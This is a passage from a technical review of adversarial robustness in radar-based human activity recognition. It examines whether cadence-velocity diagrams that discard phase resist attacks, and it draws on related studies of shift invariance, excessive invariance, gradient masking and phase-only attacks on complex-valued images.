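The experiment is also limited by how few falls it includes. The 438 recordings cover six activities, an average of 73 each, and falls are probably rarer because the older participants did not record any. Even with 73 falls, a detection rate of 88% would have a confidence interval of about ±7 percentage points. Czerkawski and colleagues do not report CVD results for individual activities, so an increase in missed falls could go unnoticed if overall accuracy stayed the same.

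### The missing controls

Changing from a map to a CVD moves the data from the time domain to the cadence domain and also drops the phase of the second transform. Czerkawski and colleagues attribute the robustness to the missing phase, but they did not test an input that changes the domain and keeps the phase.

| Input | Time or cadence | Phase of the second transform | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
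| Complex Doppler-time map | Time | No second transform | Yes |
| CVD | Cadence | Dropped | Yes |
| Complex second transform | Cadence | Kept | No |
| Spectrogram | Time | No second transform | No |

The complex second transform is the most important missing input. It is reversible, so it holds the same information as the map. If networks trained on it resisted PGD about as well as the CVD networks, the gain would come from the change of domain. If they failed as badly as the map networks, the explanation based on phase would be much stronger.

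A spectrogram would show whether discarding the map's own angles is enough. It would also help account for the difference in how many values an attacker can change. The map has 32,768 values, in two channels of 128 by 128 cells, while a CVD with the same dimensions has 16,384 because a magnitude needs only one channel. A separate study by Czerkawski and colleagues compares formats for the complex map, but it does not replace a control in this experiment.

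Two more questions about the attack are whether a limit of 0.1 is equally strict for maps and CVDs, and how accuracy changes with the limit. Both ordinary map networks already have 0% accuracy at 0.1, so the experiment does not show how small a perturbation would have been enough. Testing attacks from very weak to strong would show whether CVD networks have wider margins or fail in the same way at a slightly higher limit. The first published version, from Czerkawski and colleagues at the 2022 International Radar Symposium, did not state the limit or the number of steps.

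### A partial replication with a different result

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment exactly. The closest attempt is by Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robustness Analysis of Radar Micro-Doppler Classification for Human Activity Recognition*. They trained ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, on the Glasgow recordings and on radar recordings of people swimming, floating or struggling in water. They then tried to make the network more robust with a CVD, adversarial training and augmentation.

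Their tests used nine *corruptions*, or damage that could occur without an attacker, such as added noise, dropped frames, a masked stretch of time or a faster movement. For each corruption, they added up a network's error rates over several severity levels and divided the total by the plain ResNet-18's total. If the plain network misclassifies 10%, 20% and 30% of recordings at three levels and another misclassifies 15%, 30% and 45%, the second network's score is 90/60, or 1.5. A score above 1 means that the remedy increased errors.

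| Remedy | Accuracy, Glasgow | Mean corruption error, Glasgow | Accuracy, water | Mean corruption error, water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 1.00 | 88.7% | 1.00 |
| CVD | 93.5% | 1.30 | 78.5% | 1.71 |
| Adversarial training | 94.8% | 0.73 | 87.2% | 0.78 |
| Time-warping and masking | 95.8% | 0.70 | 90.9% | 0.73 |
| Image augmentation | 96.9% | 0.80 | 87.5% | 0.99 |
| Both augmentations and adversarial training | 93.8% | 0.79 | 88.4% | 0.68 |

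The CVD is the only remedy in the table that raised the mean error. On the Glasgow recordings, it greatly reduced the errors from a stronger background (0.28) and added noise (0.49), but doubled those from dropped frames (2.05). Changing the pace of a movement gave scores of 1.62 on the Glasgow recordings and 3.31 in water. Andén and Mallat's argument predicts this sensitivity to pace. Zhou and colleagues report marginal gains from the CVD indoors in their conclusion, but their mean of 1.30 contradicts this.

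A CVD is poorly suited to the recordings in water because each clip was short and often captured only part of a swimming stroke, which left little rhythm to measure. Zhou and colleagues think the transform made it harder for the network to find local patterns of movement.

Adversarial training is designed to counter deliberate attacks, but it also helped with ordinary damage. Zhou and colleagues used the same settings as in the earlier experiment, 20 steps and a limit of 0.1. The network made fewer errors on eight of the nine corruptions in the Glasgow recordings and on all nine in water, though its accuracy on clean recordings fell by 1 to 1.6 points.

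It is unclear how far this contradicts the result of Czerkawski and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Zhou and colleagues reported neither accuracy under PGD nor accuracy under a pure delay, the two tests in which the CVD had done well. They also define the CVD differently, as a Fourier transform along time without taking the magnitude, and stress that it loses no information. If they trained on that complex transform, they in effect ran part of the missing control and found that changing the domain while keeping the phase brought no general robustness. Removing the phase could then still explain the earlier gains. If they took the magnitude before training, which is common, their results show that an input designed to ignore delay can be more fragile under other changes in timing. In either case, the CVD's advantage does not extend to damage in general.

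Zhou and colleagues also found signs of shortcut learning that phase does not explain. Maps of which cells influenced the decision suggested that ResNet-18 relied partly on the background, especially for people floating in water, who hardly move. Combining augmentation with adversarial training made it rely more on the movement.

Building knowledge into the training helped in a more recent test of damaged radar data. *Soft Temporal Alignment Distillation for Camera-to-mmWave Radar Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compares radar networks that learned partly from a camera-based network with one trained on radar alone. When the researchers deleted 60% of the radar points at test time, accuracy fell from 87.0% to 70.2% for the radar-only network and from 89.2% to 80.5% for a network trained with the camera-based network's help. The spread between repeated runs was as large as 8 points, so the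 advantage is likely, but its size is uncertain.

### Attacks on other radar networks

Earlier work confirms that radar networks are easy to attack. Ozbulak, Vandersmissen and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability*, attacked networks that recognise six hand gestures from sequences of pictures of distance and velocity. No person appeared in both the training and test data. Attacks using the networks' gradients forced a chosen wrong answer in 97% to 100% of cases. In the attack most similar to PGD, the median change to any value was only about 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. The inputs differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but perturbations far below the limit of 0.1 might also have defeated the map networks in the phase experiment.

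Transfer attacks succeeded less often, in 18% to 79% of cases. The rate was highest between two networks of the same design trained on different people. Ozbulak and colleagues also tried changing only the gesture-free filler frames they had added to short recordings. With access to the gradients, they fooled the networks this way in 84% and 74% of cases. A network can thus depend on parts of a recording that contain no evidence about the activity, which is what supporters of designed inputs worry about.

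Some later tests are too small to support firm conclusions. *Differentially Private Integrated Decision Gradients (IDG-DP) for Radar-based Human Activity Recognition* (2024) describes attacks on recordings of ten people performing three activities, with a test set of 30 recordings. At 50% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval for a test of that size is about ±18 percentage points.

Nearly all these attackers can edit the network's input after the radar has recorded it. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), a survey, finds that most attacks on activity recognition have been digital in this way. An attacker outside the system has to change the radio signal instead, and that change need not stay within any per-cell limit. In *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks* (2026), the attacker is a second radar whose signal adds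 a peak that looks like a real object.

Loupa, Argyriou and Liu (2025), in *The micro-Doppler Attack Against AI-based Human Activity Classification from Wireless Signals*, simulated an attack on systems that recognise movement from reflected Wi-Fi. The attacker is the Wi-Fi transmitter, which adds artificial frequency shifts to its signal. Without the attack, a convolutional network classified spectrograms of simulated pedestrians and cyclists with 88.5% accuracy. The attack could reduce accuracy to below 10%, and it worked best when the transmitter used a new shift for every frame, which smeared the spectrogram.

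A constant shift of 100 Hz was slightly less effective, but it is more revealing about designed inputs because dropping the phase would give no protection against it. The shift moves the whole spectrogram along the velocity axis, as Czerkawski and colleagues did with their maps. On the Glasgow radar's map, 100 Hz would be about 13 rows, and a CVD would move by the same amount.

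## Whether removing phase can protect against adversarial attack

Removing phase can weaken an attack, but it can also make the classes harder to tell apart. Both effects follow from one inequality. Let F be a Fourier transform scaled to preserve length, so that ‖Fx‖ = ‖x‖ for every signal x. The magnitudes of two complex numbers never differ by more than the distance between the numbers. Applying this at every frequency gives

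‖ |Fx| − |Fy| ‖ ≤ ‖Fx − Fy‖ = ‖x − y‖

Removing phase never increases the distance between x and y, whether y is an attacked copy of x or a recording from another class. It therefore improves robustness only if it shrinks the attack by more than it shrinks the margin between classes.

An attacker who knows about the transform can keep it from shrinking the attack at all by changing only the magnitudes, which makes the two sides of the inequality equal. Against such an attacker, removing phase can't increase the margin of the best possible classifier. It helps only when training on the full signal would have produced a classifier with a needlessly small margin.

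Three pairs of signals show how much depends on what separates the classes:

| Difference between the classes | Distance in the signal | Distance in the magnitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Faint tone of length 0.05, with opposite phase | 0.1 | 0 |
| Strong tone of length 3 or 1, with the same phase | 2 | 2 |
| Slow then fast, or fast then slow | 2.8 | 0 |

Suppose most recordings differ in the strong tone, but an accident of data collection makes the faint tone a perfect predictor. A network trained on the full signal may rely on the faint tone, which gives it a margin of 0.05. A network trained without phase has to use the strong tone and can reach a margin of 1. An attack of length 0.1 then fails. The last row shows the fall and the sitting-down movement that share a cadence-velocity diagram (CVD). Removing phase leaves no margin between them, so no training method can help.

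### A white dot and a black dot

Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, studied this loss of margin with two images, a white dot on grey and a black dot on grey. With grey as 0, white as 1 and black as −1, the images are a distance of 2 apart. Every Fourier coefficient of one image is the negative of the other's, so the distance between the two images' Fourier magnitudes is zero.

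The value used for grey makes a small difference. If grey is 1, white is 2 and black is 0, the image with the white dot is slightly brighter on average, so its magnitude at frequency zero is larger. The two sets of magnitudes are then 2/√d apart, where d is the number of pixels, or 0.016 for a 128 by 128 image.

Singla and colleagues arrive at the same number without a Fourier transform. They consider linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum w·x with a threshold, and require them to give the same answer for every circular shift of a training image. In a circular shift, pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the other. Averaged over all shifts, the weighted sum is

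f(w) · f(x), with f(x) = (x₁ + … + x_d)/√d

The average weighted sum for a class lies between the lowest and highest sums in that class, so the gap between the two classes is at most f(w) times the difference in f between them. For a weight vector of length 1, f(w) is at most 1 and reaches 1 only when all the weights are equal, so the best classifier of this kind uses only average brightness.

For the two dots, the margin, which Singla and colleagues define as the whole gap between the classes, falls from 2 to 2/√d. An attacker has to cross only half of that gap. In a 128 by 128 image, darkening every pixel by about 0.00006 brings the white dot to the threshold.

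An infinitely wide two-layer convolutional network that averages over all positions also provably draws the same boundary between the dots. Real networks behaved similarly. A perturbation of length about 1/√d was enough to change a shift-invariant network's answer, while it took one of length about 1 to change the answer of a fully connected network, which treats every pixel position separately.

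Shift invariance does not have to reduce robustness this much. A white dot in one place and a black dot in another are still √2, or about 1.41, apart. A rule that finds the pixel farthest from grey and checks whether it is lighter or darker ignores shifts completely, yet an attacker needs a perturbation of length 0.71 to change its answer. Most of the loss comes from averaging over positions or taking Fourier magnitudes, and there are other ways to ignore a shift. Aligning recordings in time worked as well as the CVD in the gait study by Seifert, Schäfer and colleagues, although an attacker could then target the alignment step.

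The example with the dots also exaggerates the danger for radar. Moving a 5.8 GHz radar about 13 mm closer to a person shifts the phase of the whole Doppler-time map by 180 degrees, which multiplies every value by −1. The person is still doing the same thing, so a designer wants the two maps to look alike. The loss matters when the removed phase distinguishes one activity from another.

### Shift invariance in trained networks

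Singla and colleagues next looked for the effect in real data, using MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). Fully connected networks and fully shift-invariant convolutional networks had similar accuracy on unaltered pictures, but the fully connected networks kept more of their accuracy under projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks, especially when the attack budget was large.

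Their most controlled test changed only the padding, the border of pixels that a network copies from the opposite edge before it applies its filters. The network gave a digit and a randomly shifted copy the same label 18% of the time without padding and 98% with the most padding. The networks that labeled shifted digits more consistently were less robust to PGD.

Larger networks showed the same pattern. On photographs of house numbers, ResNets were more accurate than fully connected networks when not attacked but less accurate under a strong attack. On ImageNet, the older AlexNet gave two shifted copies of an image the same label 78% of the time, compared with over 85% for the other convolutional networks. AlexNet was also more robust than they were. Vision transformers, which have no built-in shift invariance, were more robust than ResNets trained on the same images. These networks differ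 in many other ways, so the comparisons are weaker evidence than the padding test.

Singla and colleagues also found a case in which shift invariance helps. They made artificial signals of 2,000 samples in two versions. In one, each class consisted of unrelated random signals. In the other, one class contained sine and cosine waves at odd frequencies and the other class those at even frequencies. The table gives the average length of the perturbation needed to change a network's answer:

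| Signals | Number per class | Fully connected | Shift-invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50 | 0.113 | 0.033 |
| Random | 200 | 0.060 | 0.024 |
| Odd or even frequencies | 50 | 0.129 | 0.272 |
| Odd or even frequencies | 200 | 0.103 | 0.326 |

Shifted copies of a single random signal can spread over all 2,000 dimensions, which leaves little distance between the classes. A shifted sine wave is always a mixture of the sine and the cosine at the same frequency, so all its shifted copies lie in the same two dimensions. These waves are also as far apart in their Fourier magnitudes as they were in the signal.

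This helps explain where a CVD could improve robustness. Styles of walking differ largely in rhythm, much like the classes of odd and even frequencies. A fall happens once and has no rhythm, so there is less reason to expect the same benefit. In their radar experiment, Czerkawski and colleagues combined both kinds of movement in one accuracy figure.

### When a network ignores too much

A standard attack looks for small changes that alter the network's answer, so it can't reveal when a network gives the same answer even though the activity itself has changed. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) call this failure excessive invariance in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*.

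One experiment used a network whose calculations can run backwards. The network converts an image's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers, uses 1,000 of them to choose among the 1,000 ImageNet classes and ignores the rest. The researchers combined the 1,000 numbers from one image with the ignored numbers from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same class probabilities as the first. An ordinary ResNet had the same weakness, which the researchers found by using gradients to search for such pictures.

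A CVD has this kind of blind spot by design, since an attack on phase alone can reorder a movement without changing the diagram. But a network that receives the full input can also learn to ignore too much of it. Jacobsen and colleagues added a single pixel to each MNIST digit, whose position revealed the class. An ordinary network made no errors on the training images but misclassified 74% of test digits that lacked the pixel. When they used background textures as the clue and shuffled them for the test, the error rate was 88%.

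Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this partly to the usual training objective, which rewards correct answers but doesn't require the network to use all the evidence for them. They added a penalty for leaving information about the class in the ignored numbers. In their reversible network, this reduced the error rate from 57% to 35% on images without the extra pixel, and from 74% to 60% on images with shuffled textures. Training can therefore help a network use evidence it would otherwise learn to ignore, but it can't recover information that the input format leaves out.

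Defences against small perturbations can make excessive invariance worse, so that a network ignores more of the changes that should alter its answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, attribute this to a mismatch between the norm used to measure a change and the change's effect on the meaning of an image. A change can be large under the norm and leave the meaning intact, or be small and turn a 3 into a 5. If the perturbation budget used in training is large enough to include changes that turn a 3 into a 5, the network learns to label the resulting 5 as a 3.

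The researchers tested this by altering MNIST digits until people read them differently. They could change each pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the networks had a mathematical guarantee of at least 87% accuracy against every attack within this limit. On 100 automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched people's only 63% of the time. On 50 digits that one of the researchers altered by hand, its label matched people's 12% of the time. The guarantee was mathematically correct, but it relied on the assumption that no change within the limit could alter the true label.

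Networks trained against larger perturbations made more of these errors. Even a training limit below 0.1 made a network more vulnerable than one with no defence. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem without solving it.

The same mismatch could affect radar. The echo from an arm is usually much weaker than the echo from the torso. If the arm's echo stays below 0.1 in every cell of the map, an attacker who can change each cell by up to 0.1 can erase it. A network whose output stays the same under every such attack can't be using the arm, even if the arm distinguishes drinking from sitting still. High accuracy under attack would then partly reflect a failure to use relevant evidence. Checking this would require recordings in which the activity changes but the input barely does.

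### What a limit of 0.1 allows

Czerkawski and colleagues let PGD change each input value by up to 0.1, for both maps and CVDs. The maximum Euclidean length of the total change is 0.1 times the square root of the number of values, which is 18.1 for a map with 32,768 values and 12.8 for a CVD of the same dimensions with 16,384 values. The total change to a map could therefore be about 1.4 times as long as the change to a CVD.

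The scaling of the second Fourier transform can matter much more. Over 128 time steps, an unscaled transform makes every signal √128, or about 11.3, times as long as a length-preserving one does. Dividing the unscaled result by 128 makes it 11.3 times as short. An attacker who leaves the phases alone can carry a change in the diagram back to the map, where its length depends on the scaling:

| Attacked input | Longest change to the input | The same change measured in the map |
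|---|---|---|
| Map | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| CVD, length-preserving | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| CVD, unscaled | 12.8 | 1.1 |
| CVD, divided by 128 | 12.8 | 145 |

Depending on how the transform was scaled, the attack on the CVD was either one-sixteenth as long as the attack on the map or eight times as long. Czerkawski and colleagues don't report the scaling or any attempt to match the budgets. Common numerical software leaves the transform unscaled by default. If they used that default and didn't rescale the CVD afterwards, weaker attacks could account for much of its advantage.

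Matching the total length of the changes would still leave a difference in their shape. An attacker who edits the map can add 0.1 to every cell of one row. A length-preserving transform puts this whole change into one cell of the CVD, where it amounts to 1.13, so a limit of 0.1 per CVD cell would forbid it. But an attacker who edits the CVD directly can create diagrams that no radar signal could produce, such as one with a negative magnitude.

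### Robustness without any loss of information

Changing how the data represents a task can alter robustness even when no information is lost. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) show this in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, using images whose pixels take random values between 0 and 1. If the class depends only on whether the first pixel is above 0.5, an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.1 can reverse the class when that pixel is between 0.4 and 0.6, which is true of 20% of images.

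A reversible transform can rearrange the same data so that the class depends on whether the average pixel is above 0.5. A perfect classifier still makes no errors without an attack. But the average of many random pixels is almost always close to 0.5, so an attacker who can move it by 0.1 now succeeds on at least 99.8% of images with 16,384 pixels. A change from the time domain to the cadence domain could alter robustness in the same way, whether or not the engineer then drops the phase.

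Ding and colleagues also altered real images while keeping their content recognisable. On CIFAR-10, they pushed pixel values towards 0 and 1. At the setting they call level 16, a value of 0.6 becomes 0.91 and a value of 0.4 becomes 0.09. They smoothed MNIST digits instead, which creates more intermediate values. They trained and tested new networks on each version:

| Images | Ordinary training, no attack | Adversarial training, under attack |
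|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, pushed towards 0 and 1 | 92.9% | 79.4% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, most strongly smoothed | 99.0% | 83.1% |

The attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST. Accuracy without an attack barely changed, while accuracy under attack rose by 36 points in one case and fell by 12 in the other. Adjusting the brightness curve of CIFAR-10 photographs, as a camera might, also changed the result. Radar engineers make a comparable choice when they express a spectrogram in decibels, so two laboratories could measure different robustness with the same recordings and network.

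Greater distance between the classes does not fully explain the difference in robustness. Ding and colleagues rescaled the original MNIST digits and a purely black-and-white version so that, by the researchers' measure, the classes were only as far apart as those of smoothed digits. At one such distance, adversarially trained networks under attack were 91.3% accurate on the smoothed digits, 94.6% on the rescaled originals and 98.6% on the rescaled black-and-white ones. The results also changed little when the attack could push pixels below 0 or above 1, so lack of room near these limits is not the main cause.

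They also ran an experiment similar to Smith's thought experiment about line drawings, converting Fashion-MNIST images to edges. After adversarial training, the conversion raised accuracy under attack from 65.3% to 86.6%. After ordinary training, it lowered accuracy without an attack from 92.7% to 88.3%, as Smith predicted. However, the attack changed the finished drawings, whose pixels were already black or white. An attacker who alters the photograph first could still exploit the edge detector's threshold. The experiment therefore shows that drawings are easier to defend when the attacker has to alter the drawing itself, but it does not show that edge detection protects the camera image.

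### Why earlier defences failed

Many earlier defences placed a processing step in front of a network to remove adversarial perturbations. Researchers often tested them with attacks that didn't properly account for this step. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, including several that process the input. Its attacks reduced the accuracy of all thirteen below the published figures, in most cases to that of a network without the defence. Nearly all the papers that proposed these defences had already tried attacks adapted to them.

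Some processing steps keep an attack from finding inputs that fool the network without making the network robust. If a step rounds every value to the nearest tenth, changing 0.62 to 0.63 does not affect the output. The gradient is zero, so PGD does not change the input. But changing the value to 0.66 produces 0.7 instead of 0.6, which may be enough to fool the network. Researchers call this *gradient masking*, because an attack exists but the gradient does not point to it.

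A standard attack runs the real processing step when calculating the network's answer, but replaces it with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. For steps that remove noise, treating the output as equal to the input often works. If a defence processes the input randomly, the attacker averages the gradients over many random draws. Attackers can also use search methods that need only the network's outputs.

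A poor choice of attack goal caused other failures. Attacks in some papers maximised a quantity that could rise without producing a wrong answer, so even a perfect search would have failed. Other papers reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues conclude that no single attack is enough for every defence, and recommend attacking the complete system, especially its preprocessing. They do not claim that the ideas behind the defences are worthless.

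One of the thirteen defences used a sparse Fourier transform, which keeps only the strongest frequencies. This defence also did poorly in the study of excessive invariance, where Tramèr and colleagues changed a few pixels so that people read a digit differently. The defended network's labels matched people's on 38% of the changed digits, compared with 80% for an undefended network. This transform differs from a CVD, but the result shows that a Fourier step can give little protection and still make a network less sensitive to meaningful changes.

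A CVD is less likely to mask gradients than a step that rounds values or adds randomness, because the magnitude of a complex number changes smoothly except at zero. Other steps in the processing chain can mask gradients, such as a noise filter that sets weak cells to zero, or a logarithm, whose gradient becomes very large near zero. Czerkawski and colleagues calculated gradients only from the CVD onwards, so these earlier steps could not mask them, but the experiment also did not test whether these steps resist an attack.

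In their tests, PGD may have missed some successful attacks. After adversarial training, the smaller CVD network was 80% accurate against PGD using that network's gradients, but 78% accurate against attacks copied from the larger network. An attack with full access should lower accuracy at least as much as a copied one. The difference is about nine recordings, so it may be chance, but it is a reason to try stronger searches before accepting the CVD figures.

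### A fair test of the CVD

A fair test would start from the same radar samples for both inputs and treat every later step as part of the network under attack. The gradient can pass back through the transform. If g is the gradient of the network's error with respect to the magnitudes |Fx|, the gradient with respect to x is

F⁻¹( g · Fx/|Fx| )

The attacker gives each entry of g the phase the signal already has at that frequency, then transforms back. For a CVD, the calculation continues from the Doppler-time map back through the resizing and the short-time Fourier transform to the samples.

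An attacker who alters the samples is also limited to maps that a real signal could produce. In the radar experiment, each sample contributes to four overlapping windows, so changing it affects neighbouring columns of the map together. An attacker who edits the map directly can change those columns independently, even when no real signal would produce the result. Testing only on maps and CVDs therefore provides little evidence about which system is safer against somebody who transmits a signal towards the radar.

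The budget should be the same share of each recording's length, as in the MRI tests by Genzel and colleagues. This also has a physical meaning, because the square of the length is the signal's energy. A limit of 1% of the length allows the attacker 0.01% of the recorded energy. Researchers could then compare the two networks as follows:

1. Increase the budget from zero until both networks fail. Accuracy that stays high even when the attacker can replace one recording with another means that the search is not working.
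2. Start each search from several random points, and repeat it with attacks that need no gradients.
3. Count a recording as correct only if the network withstands every attack, including those copied from other networks.
4. Test the complex second transform as well, to separate the change of domain from the loss of phase.
5. Check that the attacked recordings still show the original activity, and add pairs whose activities differ but whose CVDs are nearly the same.

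Testing several budgets matters because an advantage at a small budget can disappear at a larger one. The network that Crawford and colleagues trained on filtered photographs looked fairly robust at a budget of 3/255 but failed almost completely at 8/255.

Researchers have recently begun to attack the signal itself, as in the 2025 Wi-Fi simulation by Loupa and colleagues and the 2026 study of millimetre-wave imaging. Neither study compares maps with CVDs. That comparison would settle whether removing phase protects a radar network, but it has yet to be done.

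## Whether phase is the fragile part of the signal

Dropping phase is a sensible defence if phase carries more of the brittle patterns than magnitude does. Studies of radar recordings of people, radar images of the ground, MRI scans and photographs disagree on whether it does. They also define phase differently. In Doppler-time maps and other complex-valued images, phase is the angle of each cell or pixel. A photograph's pixels have no angle, so for photographs "phase" means the phase of the image's Fourier transform. This determines where each pattern lies, much as the phase that the cadence-velocity diagram (CVD) drops determines when a pattern occurs.

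### The same radar recordings in different formats

Czerkawski and colleagues compared ten input formats on the Glasgow recordings, which they also used in their CVD experiment. They trained the same network design separately on each format and tested each trained network on 438 recordings, first clean and then with random noise as strong as the signal.

They also trained a joint model with five separate stacks of convolutional layers, for the real part, the imaginary part, the magnitude, the wrapped phase and the unwrapped phase. The model adds up the outputs of the stacks and passes the sum to a shared classifier. Each training step used only two stacks, chosen at random, so the model had to learn from all five. At test time, the researchers could supply any combination. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

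| Input | Separate, clean | Separate, noise | Joint, clean | Joint, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 85.6 | 68.3 | 92.0 | 86.3 |
| Real and imaginary parts | 81.5 | 74.9 | 90.4 | 89.3 |
| Wrapped phase | 23.7 | 22.4 | 61.6 | 46.1 |
| Unwrapped phase | 76.9 | 37.4 | 87.7 | 76.0 |
| Magnitude and unwrapped phase | 79.7 | 53.2 | 93.8 | 91.6 |

Among the separately trained networks, the one given only magnitude did best on clean recordings, but its score fell 17 points in noise, compared with 7 for the one given real and imaginary parts. Its 4-point lead on clean recordings could be chance, since the 95% interval for such a difference is about ±5 points. Its 7-point deficit in noise is only just outside the corresponding interval of ±6 points.

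Czerkawski and colleagues do not explain why magnitude did worse in noise, but a likely reason is that a magnitude cannot be negative. In an empty cell, noise pushes the real and imaginary parts down as often as up, so a filter that averages neighbouring cells cancels much of it. But noise can only raise the cell's magnitude above 0, by about 1.25σ on average if the noise has standard deviation σ in each part, and averaging doesn't remove this background.

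In the joint model, adding unwrapped phase to magnitude raised accuracy on clean recordings by 1.8 points, or eight recordings, which is too few to rule out chance. In noise, it raised accuracy by 5.3 points, with an interval of about ±4. Unwrapped phase alone was more fragile than magnitude alone, since noise lowered the joint model's accuracy by 12 points with only phase and by 6 with only magnitude. However, the model lost less accuracy to noise when it used both than when it used either alone.

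Combining the two formats can help because their errors tend to fall on different recordings. The joint model misclassified 35 recordings from magnitude alone, and it gave the same wrong answer from unwrapped phase on only about 10 of them. Eight recordings were classified correctly only from unwrapped phase, and two only from magnitude. A small additional classifier trained on the outputs of all five stacks reached 94.7% accuracy on clean recordings.

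This is evidence against discarding the map's angles merely because they are noisy. However, the noise was random, and a deliberate attack could affect the formats differently. The study also used only one collection of recordings and one split.

### Wrapping and unwrapping

Wrapped phase alone scored 23.7%, not far above the 17% expected from guessing among six activities. The cause is largely the way wrapping writes down an angle. Suppose the angle in one row of the map increases by 100° from each column to the next:

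| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwrapped | 0° | 100° | 200° | 300° | 400° |
| Wrapped | 0° | 100° | −160° | −60° | 40° |

A convolutional filter computes weighted sums of neighbouring values, so it can easily detect a steady increase of 100°. But the wrapped row also contains a drop of 260° that doesn't correspond to anything in the movement. The position of the drop depends on the person's distance from the radar. If the person stands 6.5 mm farther from the 5.8 GHz radar, the row starts at 90° and the drop comes one column earlier.

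The joint model reached 61.6% with wrapped phase, so wrapped phase still contains useful information, which the separately trained network evidently failed to extract. Czerkawski and colleagues also calculated how strongly each input cell influenced the output. For wrapped phase, the influence was spread almost evenly over the map, including the highest velocities, where human movement leaves little signal. They conclude that wrapped phase makes a network more likely to learn accidental patterns from the training data. This supports the case for designed inputs, but the remedy they found was to unwrap the phase rather than drop it.

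Unwrapping goes through each row in time order. Whenever two neighbouring angles differ by more than 180°, it shifts all later angles up or down by 360°. One mistake therefore leaves the rest of the row off by 360°. Noise makes mistakes more common, which may be why the separately trained network fell from 76.9% to 37.4% with unwrapped phase.

Fast movement can also cause unwrapping errors. Each map was resized to 128 columns before the phase was computed, so the columns of a five-second clip are about 39 ms apart. At 5.8 GHz, a surface moving faster than about 0.33 m/s changes the phase by more than 180° between columns. Unwrapped phase therefore probably doesn't accurately record how far a fast limb has moved, even though it helped the classifier.

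### When phase holds the timing

How much phase contributes to radar activity recognition depends on the picture it comes from. Yang and colleagues trained networks on three kinds of picture, with and without phase. For a convolutional network with five blocks of layers, the accuracies were:

| Picture | Magnitude | Magnitude and phase | Real and imaginary parts | Complex-valued network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
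| Distance over time | 90.4% | 90.4% | 89.1% | 89.3% |
| Distance and velocity | 66.2% | 66.0% | 76.6% | 76.4% |
| Velocity over time | 86.2% | 84.7% | 84.6% | 86.6% |

Phase helped only with pictures of distance and velocity, where it added about 10 points. These pictures come from a Fourier transform along the time axis, so the phase holds the information about when something happened, as it does in the second transform of a CVD. The other two pictures have a time axis, which shows the timing without phase. The gain suggests that the phase a CVD drops can be valuable evidence about an activity.

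Supplying magnitude and phase as two channels brought no gain, although they hold the same information as the real and imaginary parts, plausibly because wrapped phase has jumps. Yang and colleagues conclude that the phase of a spectrogram holds little information about activities, at least in their data. The results of Czerkawski and colleagues are compatible with this, because real and imaginary parts did no better than magnitude on their clean recordings either. Only unwrapped phase added anything to magnitude, and Yang and colleagues do not report trying it.

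The evidence doesn't show whether phase makes a network less reliable with new people. Yang and colleagues tested networks on people left out of training, but they represented pictures of distance over time as magnitudes and pictures of distance and velocity as complex values. They never compared the two formats on the same type of picture.

Radar engineers still build systems that don't use the radar map's phase values. *Robust Continuous Human Activity Recognition Using Deep Learning and Distributed Radar Sensors* (2026) describes a network that combines spectrograms from five radars. The processing sets negative values to zero and then takes a logarithm, which compresses the difference between strong and weak echoes.

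### Attacks confined to phase

The most direct test of whether phase is easier to attack comes from Eilers, Duhme and Jiang (2026), in *Perturbing the Phase*. They worked with complex-valued images from two sources, radar images of the ground and MRI scans of the prostate. An ordinary attack may move each complex value X to any point Z closer than ε. Their *phase attack* must also keep the size of the value the same:

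|Z − X| < ε and |Z| = |X|

The attack can thus only turn the value around a circle. Turning it by an angle φ moves it a straight-line distance of 2|X| · sin(φ/2), so the largest permitted turn is

φ = 2 · arcsin( ε / (2|X|) )

The point on the opposite side of the circle is 2|X| away. If that distance is no greater than ε, the whole circle lies within the budget and the attacker can choose any angle. With ε = 0.01, the limits are:

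| Size of the value | Largest turn |
|---|---|
| 0.004 | Any angle |
| 0.01 | 60° |
| 0.1 | 5.7° |
| 1 | 0.57° |

At each step, the attack uses the gradient to find which way to turn the angle to increase the network's error. A matching *magnitude attack* keeps the angle fixed and changes only the size, which cannot fall below zero.

Eilers and colleagues attacked real-valued and complex-valued versions of two common network designs, ResNet and ConvNeXt. Single-step phase attacks did less damage than single-step unrestricted attacks, but with many steps, phase attacks did more. On the radar images, many-step phase attacks brought every network's score to zero whenever the limit was 0.01 or higher, which unrestricted attacks did not do at any strength tested. Magnitude attacks generally did the least damage.

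An unrestricted attacker can use any phase attack, so the best unrestricted attack must do at least as much damage as the best phase attack. The reversal evidently occurred because the search for unrestricted attacks missed stronger ones. Eilers and colleagues suspect that the restriction makes the search easier. If so, the search for magnitude attacks may have missed stronger ones too, and the comparison between phase and magnitude is less certain than it appears from the scores.

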